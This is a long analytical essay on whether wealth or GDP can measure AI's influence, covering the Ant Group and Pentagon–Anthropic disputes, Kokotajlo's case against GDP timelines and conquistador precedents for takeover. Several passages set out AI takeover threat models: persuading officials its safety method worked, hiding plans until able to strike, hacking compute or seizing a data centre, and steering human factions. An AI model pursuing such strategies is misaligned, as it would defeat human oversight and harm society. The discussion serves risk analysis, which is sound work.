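China's government achieved a milder result much faster. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was due to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, then a record, and valued the company at about $313 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled just over half of Ant's votes, gave a speech criticising financial regulators and comparing China's banks to pawnshops. Individual investors still ordered about $3 trillion of shares.

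On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two executives, and published draft rules that would require online lenders to supply at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant was then supplying about 2% of the roughly 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans it arranged. If the rule had covered all of them, Ant would have had to increase its own funding from 34 billion yuan to 510 billion. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing because the changed rules might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions. The regulators had reason for concern, since Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the risk.

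Regulators made Ant reorganise under the central bank's supervision and fined it about $1 billion in 2023, but nobody confiscated it, and it kept Alipay and its billion or so users. A share buyback in 2023 valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of the 2020 figure. Ma also gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from over 50% to about 6%. This loss of control did not change the shareholders' economic interests, so an account of Ma's wealth would not have shown it.

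### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more limited powers over Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

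That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from agencies and contractors. Alternatively, he might take the opposite view of the company and use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

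Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the formal designation on 3 March under two separate laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, knew of only one publicly reported use of these powers before. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, and the courts reached different results:

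| Government measure | Legal basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| End all federal use of Anthropic's products | President's directive | Unlawful retaliation for protected speech (California, 27 August) |
| Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth's directive, with no statute behind it | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Exclude Anthropic from national security systems | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
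| Exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. She accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and she left the department free to choose another supplier. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a narrower question. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail to do what the military needed, not a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says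 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and held that the definition depended on what the company did.

Thayer (2026) makes a serious case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. On that reasoning, the department feared influence that does not appear on a balance sheet, because whoever trains a model can shape what it will refuse to do for a customer of any size.

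The contract was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter, a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and $16.3 billion in the whole first half of the year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). The danger came from how customers and partners reacted. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cut its defence-related revenue by half or more and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

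Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, after less than a month, and she attributed the company's continued good fortune partly to that. The company's growth therefore does not show that the government's anger was harmless. The appeals judges were less sympathetic to the company. When they refused to suspend the other designation in April, they weighed the government's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

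A government can force a company's products off the market without taking anyone's shares. In June the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the same document.

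Investors still put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings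 for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, and other agencies can buy from the company.

### What business gets without asking

These disputes stand out because governments seldom start them. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, executives decide how many people to hire and where to build, and their decisions largely determine whether voters have jobs. Voters tend to remove governments that preside over unemployment. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they usually can't order it to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

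The 1982 article *The Market as Prison* describes how legislators are punished for proposing a rule that is costly to business. Firms expect lower profits and hire fewer people, and the legislators lose votes at the next election. The firms don't have to intend this. They don't need lobbyists or campaign spending either if legislators foresee the result and drop the rule. Lukes and Haglund had this case in mind when they objected to calling owners lucky.

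Lindblom argued that although wealth needs a state to enforce it, the state also needs owners to keep investing. Its power to confiscate therefore proves little until someone works out what it would lose by using that power. His critics replied that the political advantage this gives business varies. The political scientist David Vogel noted that American business lost a long series of political fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lindblom was also writing about business as a whole, and a government may be able to ruin one company without frightening the rest.

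The Yukos case supports this view about as strongly as one case can. More capital left Russia in 2004, as Lindblom would expect, but the oil fields could not be moved, and their new owner kept pumping. In 2006 Rosneft, which by then owned the main Yukos subsidiary, sold about $10.7 billion of shares, and BP was among the buyers. With oil prices high, foreign investors helped finance the company that had gained from the seizure.

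The Ant case provides some evidence for each side. The government prevailed within days over one of the richest people in China, and the outcome lasted. Later, it wanted private investment back. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a public meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and that spring the government promised private companies fairer treatment in a new law. A property slump and American trade restrictions had given Beijing other reasons to court business, so this shift is weak evidence that the Ant decision hurt the government. If it did, the harm came years later and did little for the people who had expected to own Ant at a valuation of $313 billion.

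Lindblom wrote about jobs, but a state that relies on a few AI suppliers is in a similar position. Suppose the best model is worth $1 billion a year to a defence ministry. If the next best is worth $900 million, excluding the leading supplier costs the ministry $100 million a year, plus the trouble of switching. If the next best is worth only $300 million, excluding the leader costs $700 million a year, plus the same trouble. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down.

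Yet the Pentagon's conduct suggests that Claude was hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase the model out, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and senior White House officials soon discussed with Amodei how to work together on it. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it.

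The dispute therefore supports Lindblom in part, because the agencies' dependence on Anthropic softened the punishment but did not prevent it. It also supports the view that wealth depends on political power, because a judge applying the Constitution removed the widest measures, and Yukos had no such judge in Russia. Anthropic's wealth paid for the lawyers, but its leverage over the agencies came from a model they found hard to replace. A company with the same model and a hundredth of the money would have had much of that leverage.

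## The view that influence can arrive before wealth

If a hard-to-replace model can give its maker leverage over a government, AI might gain great influence over a whole society before economic statistics show much change. That would be a problem for the many forecasters who define the impact of advanced AI by economic growth. They look at the output of the whole economy, not the wealth of one company or system, but like people who use wealth as the measure, they assume that any influence large enough to matter will show up in monetary measures.

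### Growth as the definition of impact

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. More precisely, she meant a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half, raising annual growth from about 2.8% to about 32%. Filan pointed out that the definition doesn't specify what the software is or does. Cotra thought that was mostly an advantage, because people could discuss the effect without first settling whether AI would be one program or many, or whether it could love.

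Paul Christiano used economic growth to define the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, checked the test against estimates of past world output for the research group AI Impacts. He found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC, and the earlier one coincided with the beginning of agriculture.

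Even a slow takeoff would give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can fully substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the numbers run as follows:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – | 1.2% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
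| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 75% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years and then doubles in a single year, so this case is borderline under Christiano's test. Growth in year 1 would look ordinary in the statistics, three years before AI produced half of all output.

A growth rate also doesn't measure who gains. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. Most people in that economy would lose their main source of bargaining power despite this growth.

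### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters should care most about a point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come when an AI system seizes power, when someone deploys the system, or years earlier, and it will probably be a drawn-out period. He thinks it is reasonably likely to come before growth in gross domestic product (GDP) reaches 9% a year, his threshold for a noticeable acceleration, though he says it could also come years afterwards.

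He starts from the fact that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. Each requires certain abilities and follows them after some delay. Suppose AI systems that can run most businesses appear in year 0, and companies take six years to adopt them widely. Systems that can guide a political faction to power appear in year 2 and need only one year to do it. The faction then wins in year 3, and growth accelerates in year 6. Anyone who expects the two events to happen at the same time has to show that both the abilities and the delays match.

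Most of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on reasons why AI's influence might not match its economic power. One reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs $1 million a day could be worth the price to a political faction. That is $365 million a year, less than four millionths of world output.

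Speed is another reason influence might arrive before wealth. New products need designs, tests and factories, and their makers have to compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Wars and political contests can end before a new product reaches the market. Laws also cause some of the delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing housing or medicine, while nothing stops people from using very capable AI tools elsewhere.

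An AI system might also need to influence only a few people. Kokotajlo described the opposition to a misaligned AI in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. The system would not need an army if it could persuade officials that the safety method used to build it had worked and that its critics were paranoid, particularly since some high-status humans would already be saying so. Humans could use AI that has no aims of its own in the same way. For example, a company that dismissed the risks might use its latest models to win the argument about them. Persuasion tools might also damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI.

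Secrecy could also keep growth low, because rival superpowers in a cold war might hoard their best AI and sell little of it. Destruction may also be easier than production. Kokotajlo estimated that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. Finally, AI might improve research tools so quickly that researchers would build several better generations before one generation had affected the economy. At least one of those better generations could cause a point of no return almost at once. In the extreme case, AI would gain all the important skills at nearly the same time, and growth figures would be useless as a warning.

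These scenarios vary in quality. The ones about cost and delay rely on ordinary features of new technology, while the persuasion scenario depends on how well AI can change minds, which experiments can test. A long list of scenarios also proves less than it seems to, because someone could list as many ways for growth to come first.

### Replies to the essay

Matthew Barnett, who forecast the peaceful transfer of wealth to AI systems, supported Kokotajlo on this point. He cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who report that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer can reduce output and productivity at first, because firms have to pay to reorganise around them.

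According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could deploy one version across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. He was disputing the delay, the part of the argument that relies most on the history of other technologies.

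Christiano argues more broadly that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as great an effect on growth and military strength. In their written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, rejected that inference. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. Similarly, he thought an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans would wait to strike until it could hide all of them. He also thought that institutions would hold back the economic effects of weaker systems. For example, he argued that it makes little difference whether AI designs a vaccine in an hour or a day if regulators take months to approve it. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until such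 an AI struck.

The two disagree about how smoothly AI's abilities translate into effects in the world, and comparisons with chimpanzees or past technology can't settle the question. But Yudkowsky's position makes economic growth a less useful warning sign than Kokotajlo's does, because it implies that the growth figures would show nothing unusual.

A version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers two further objections. The first is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of the tasks people do, which could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. The second is that investors would notice profitable AI early, so forecasters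 could use the stock market value of AI companies. He agreed that this would be a significantly better proxy than GDP, so his case is mainly against using world output, and much less against using prices that reflect what investors expect.

### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and he thinks other peoples could do little by then to reverse European dominance. Yet the Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth did not accelerate much until about 1850.

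Some of these conquests began with tiny forces. Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in February 1519 with 11 ships, 500 soldiers, about 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016). The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, ruled 400 to 500 small states with a total of five to six million people, at least 10,000 for every Spanish soldier. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an earlier essay by Kokotajlo, describes how Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.

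In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards. Cortés and about a hundred others escaped to Tlaxcala, whose people had long resented Aztec power, according to a Macmillan history textbook. For the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of the winning army.

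Kokotajlo adds two similar cases. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor by ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo attributes their success to moderately better technology and to experience and cunning in diplomacy. He infers that to take over, an AI would not need godlike inventions or more power than the rest of the world combined.

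Even if Cortés's allies defeated the Aztecs, getting them to fight was influence in Dahl's sense, provided that they would not have fought anyway. Tlaxcala had resisted the empire for decades without taking its capital, so Cortés probably made a large difference. The Tlaxcalans also used him to pursue their own aims, so he deserves only part of the credit. The comparison with AI is closest here, because an AI system with no army could likewise win by advising one human faction against another.

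Barnett raised a more serious objection, that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro's expedition, which led to a civil war. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when quinine gave them some protection from malaria. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and killed Cortés's allies as well. Even if disease had reduced the Aztecs' strength by 90%, he added, a force outmatched 10,000 to one would still have been outmatched 1,000 to one.

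Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. This is a good argument about the Incas, but it is weaker for Mexico, where the largest estimates of population loss cover roughly a century rather than the two years of the war. Afonso is the best case against the disease explanation, but he took ports rather than an empire, and the Portuguese had better ships and cannon. The three cases show that counting soldiers or wealth can badly underestimate a small force. However, they all come from one region in one generation, and they leave out how often small forces fail.

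Cortés put his savings and borrowed money into the expedition, but he would not have been on a list of the richest people in the Spanish empire in 1519. His great wealth came afterwards, when the king made him a marquis with 23,000 vassals in 1529.

One reply also criticized the use of 1700 as a turning point. It used population as a rough guide to output, since the two usually grew together in poor societies. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The change was visible in the leading countries before the world total. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

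### What national accounts leave out

Growth figures can also miss AI's influence after people have begun to use it widely. GDP adds up the market value of final goods and services, so a free chatbot's answers add nothing to it directly. If someone uses the chatbot to draft a complaint to their landlord instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 unless they spend the money on something else. If they would never have hired a lawyer, GDP doesn't change, even though the complaint may persuade the landlord to return their deposit.

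Falling prices cause a different problem. Suppose households spend half their money on things AI can make cheaply and half on things it can't, such as land. If AI cuts the price of the first half tenfold, a basket that cost $100 now costs $55, so $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If AI cuts the price ten-thousandfold, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys about 2.0. The second technology makes the goods a thousand times cheaper than the first does, but real output measured with this basket is about 10% higher. Statisticians update their baskets, but people spend a smaller share of their money on AI's products as the prices fall, so those products get less weight in the new baskets.

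Economists can put a value on free services by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis do this with choice experiments, in which they offer each participant a randomly chosen sum to give up a service for a month. If half of users accept $60, the median user values a month of the service at $60. With enough different offers, the researchers can estimate the value for the whole population. In an earlier study with Felix Eggers, they enforced the choice of one in every 200 participants, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to leave for a month in 2016, and about $38 in 2017.

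Collis and Brynjolfsson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million users, its value to them came to $97 billion for 2024, roughly a third of 1% of American GDP. The leading providers' revenue from these products in the United States was only about $7 billion. Stanford University's AI Index put the value to users at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

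These sums measure benefit, not influence. A user might value a chatbot highly for fixing spreadsheets without changing any opinions because of it. Still, the surplus is more closely connected to power than revenue is, because it is what users would lose if they had to give up AI, and Harsanyi measured the strength of power by such losses. This connection holds for generative AI as a whole, but a user who lost one chatbot could switch to another, so no single provider can threaten its customers with a loss of $98 a month.

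The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that investment in categories related to AI, including software, computing equipment and data centres, contributed about one percentage point to American GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, or 39% of the total. Economists at Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for 2025 at close to zero. Much of the gap comes from imports. When an American company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same sum as an import, so GDP doesn't change.

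Both estimates describe the cost of building AI rather than what people do with it, and spending and use can change independently. If companies stopped building data centres, AI's contribution to growth would fall sharply, but hundreds of millions of people would keep asking chatbots for advice.

### Chips, electricity and factories

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would give an AI system a strategic advantage if it were far better at them than humans: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing things of economic value. Only the last is directly economic, and Bostrom valued it because wealth can buy influence, services and hardware. A system that excelled at hacking might take computing power without paying for it. Like the skills on Carlsmith's list, most of these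 have a market, but an AI system planning to seize power would have a reason not to sell them.

A stronger point in favour of economic measures is that no AI system could stay dominant without chips to run on, electricity to power them and factories to replace them. Kokotajlo's own example is a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Running one copy continuously would cost about $88 million a year, which a government could hide. Administering a country might take 10,000 copies, at $876 billion a year, roughly what the United States spent on defence in 2024. Spending on that scale would show up in the figures for electricity use and chip sales.

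The conquests support this answer too. Spain held Mexico for three centuries by sending settlers, officials and ships. Portugal had fewer resources, and in 1641 it lost Malacca, one of Afonso's most important conquests, to the better-financed Dutch. But Portugal had held the port for 130 years, and an AI system that dominated a society for even a tenth of that time could make irreversible changes.

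Physical inputs also give earlier warning than GDP, because companies have to build a data centre before any AI can run in it, whereas growth may come years after the AI does. Someone who tracks chips and electricity can estimate the maximum number of copies of a system that could be working at once. But that maximum covers all uses together, since the same chips can answer questions about recipes or advise a cabinet. And if an AI system gained control of an existing data centre, the country's stock of chips and its electricity use could stay the same.

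## The view that several measures are needed

Some researchers want to measure economic, political and social influence separately, because figures for money or chips don't show what people use an AI system for. The argument for measuring them separately is much older than AI.

### Power and energy

In *Power*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) called power the fundamental concept of social science, as energy is of physics. He argued that power, like energy, takes many forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and that none of them is the source of the rest. Wealth can come from conquest or from control over opinion, and it can also pay for either. Russell concluded that anyone who studies one form alone will go wrong at some point. He thought military historians had made this mistake and had ended up explaining victories by the accidental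 qualities of commanders. In his view, writers of his day who traced all power to economics were making an equally large mistake.

He didn't want propaganda to replace economics either. Nearly unanimous opinion can be irresistible, but people can use armies or money to produce it. His argument therefore counts as much against measuring AI's influence only by the minds it changes as against measuring it only by wealth.

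Russell's evidence came partly from democracies. The rich in California and Australia had failed to bring in Asian workers, apart from small numbers early on. They had also failed to destroy trade unions or, in Britain especially, to escape heavy taxes. Yet they could stop socialist governments from introducing socialism. Russell concluded that the rich are powerless when an issue is simple and the public has made up its mind, and get their way when opinion is divided or the question is too complicated for most people to follow. His examples don't test this conclusion. But if he was right, the same fortune gives its owner more influence on some questions than on others, and a measure of wealth is hard to interpret without a measure of how settled public opinion is.

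Taken literally, Russell's comparison of power with energy favours a single measure, which is a problem for his argument. Physicists measure heat, motion and electricity in joules because fixed rates connect them. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules in any laboratory. The comparison fails because nobody has found fixed rates between forms of power. A million dollars might win a council seat in one town and lead to a bribery charge in another. Russell gave social scientists the job of finding the laws by which one form of power turns into another. Without those laws, influence has no common unit, and separate measures are the cautious choice.

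Russell also thought that, unless something prevented it, military, economic and propaganda power would merge in one organisation, the state, and the differences between them would soon be of only historical interest. A single measure might work tolerably well in such a society, because whoever had one form of power would have the others. Separate measures therefore matter most where laws and customs keep the forms apart.

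### Four sources, and power over what people want

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of power. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared values and ritual, and economic power from control over the production and distribution of what people live on. Military power comes from organised violence, and political power from the central regulation of a territory. Mann treats the four as partly independent and thinks any broad explanation of a society must include them all.

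Mann's reason is that the most effective power combines qualities that seldom come from one source. Armies and states mostly work by commands that people knowingly obey. Markets and ideologies mostly spread without commands, and people may come to see the limits a market sets on them as natural. Some organisations reach vast numbers of people, while others win deep commitment from a few. Mann postpones the question of whether one source is ultimately primary until the end of his fourth volume, so his scheme doesn't rule out that economic power matters most in the long run.

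AI systems also work in both of these ways. A program that refuses a claim for benefits gives the claimant a specific decision to appeal. A writing assistant can lead a million people to use the same phrases without ordering them to, and they may never notice.

Influence is even harder to see when it changes what people want. Kim and colleagues describe how critics extended Dahl's idea of power in two steps. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep an issue from being debated. Steven Lukes added the power to shape people's preferences, often until they accept a decision as natural or inevitable.

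Suppose a shopping assistant spends five years encouraging the residents of a town to like large cars. The council proposes a tax on large cars, and 60% of residents vote against it, compared with 45% in a similar town without the assistant. The assistant did nothing during the campaign, so a researcher who applied Dahl's formula only to those weeks would get an M of zero. Comparing the two towns gives an M of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Harsanyi's measure would also miss the influence, as it would with the e-book readers. A researcher needs years of opinion surveys to detect the influence, and the company's accounts would at most show commission on cars.

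Baldwin warns that most power depends on its setting, so a measurement of power in one setting may not apply in another. His example is a bridge hand that is no help in poker. Power is unlike money in this respect, although he quotes a saying popular among political scientists that "power is to us what money is to the economist". Ten million people may trust a chatbot about recipes without any judge trusting it about a contract, so a score for "trust" would need to specify the subject and who trusts the chatbot. Kim and colleagues take three pitfalls from Baldwin's later work: starting from an incomplete idea of power, measuring it as a single number, and reducing it to resources such as money.

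### An index that scores groups

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index is meant to avoid those pitfalls by combining several indicators. It is modeled on the Human Development Index, which led many governments to look at health and schooling as well as income.

Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and describe it using Dahl's dimensions. A's bases are the resources it could draw on, and its means are the ways it uses them. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and the degree is Dahl's M for each action. They add what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply, and they account for the number or importance of the actors A can affect.

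For example, a technology company might have power over a university. The bases of that power might be money and computing resources, and the means might be research grants and access to models. The scope would include the topics that academics study. If a grant raised the chance that a laboratory worked on the company's preferred topic from 20% to 50%, the degree would be 0.30. The university's power over the company would be a separate entry, because universities train the company's researchers and run much of the peer review of their work.

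The index starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. There are 12 one-way relations between them, each with six dimensions, which makes 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version might divide the technology sector into ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries, many of which would need their own data. Some of the data would be poor. For example, one possible indicator of power over the political agenda is a count of press releases, which Kim and colleagues admit would not show whether anyone took up the issues in them.

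They propose to decide these details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The first round would cover whether the index is a good idea and could work, and later rounds would cover the actors, indicators and data sources. After each round, the organisers would report how much support each suggestion had, and the experts could change their answers. The process would stop when the answers settled. Anonymity is especially useful here because some of the experts have power over others. A campaigner might hesitate to contradict a well-known professor or a company that funds the campaigner's organisation.

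The index covers people and their organisations because Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors, who have wants and intentions. It counts capable AI models, like money and data, among the technology sector's bases of power. If a chatbot changed a voter's mind, the index would record this as the company's power over civil society. This keeps responsibility with people who can answer for it. But because AI systems have no entry of their own, if one pursued aims its maker didn't share, the index would credit its influence to a company that might be trying to stop it.

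As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have used the index or published scores from it. Kim and colleagues proposed it in October 2025, having worked on the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building such indices. The panel is feasible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts, who placed the centralisation of power among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm over the next five years. But asking experts to estimate the harm from a trend is easier to organise than getting them to agree on 936 entries.

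*Measuring What Matters* (2025) presents pilot results from a related project, the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI providers on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. These criteria measure how a company shares power more than how much it has, but the index handles missing evidence in a useful way. If public records confirm four of ten practices, contradict two and lack evidence on four, the company scores 40% when the unknown practices count against it and 67% when they are excluded. The index would publish both scores, along with the share of practices for which there is evidence, 60%. An index of influence would need a similar method, since the most influential companies may also be the most secretive.

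### Five powers for AI

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat AI systems as actors, a status that Kim and colleagues deny them. Under the paper's definition, a system is an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its output as a decision and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts could qualify, but markets do not, because no identifiable unit in them makes the decisions.

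The list of five powers resembles the older lists, except that it divides influence over belief into epistemic power, which determines what people treat as fact, and narrative power, which shapes how they interpret the facts.

| Form of power | Russell | Mann | Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Their examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Wealth | Economic | Economic | Automated purchasing, marketplaces for AI agents |
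| Political | Civil authority | Political | Authoritative | Decisions that people delegate, such as diagnoses |
| Social | Influence on opinion | Ideological | Epistemic and narrative | Synthetic data, ranked feeds, AI companions |
| Force | Armaments | Military | Physical | Robots, control of machinery |

*The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI's power is currently most obvious in its epistemic and narrative forms, and that control of information strengthens the other forms. The same data can help a company anticipate a market, a ministry choose a policy or an army find a target. If control of information does have this effect, a measure of epistemic power might give earlier warning than a measure of wealth. The paper offers no numbers to support its argument and does not score any AI system.

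A score for political power could easily miss that AI systems get their authority from the institutions that rely on them, and can lose it abruptly. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to assign school grades instead. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government abandoned it and returned to teachers' assessments. The algorithm had great power over university places for only a few days, so a yearly index could have recorded great power or none, depending on the date of measurement.

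### Losses that reinforce one another

Researchers can also measure how much influence people lose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize it.

These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they depend on people. Rudolf made this argument about states that rely on workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues apply it to culture as well, since even harmful ideologies have needed human followers to spread them. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, a share that would shrink if AI did most of their work. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a precedent for governments funded by taxes on AI.

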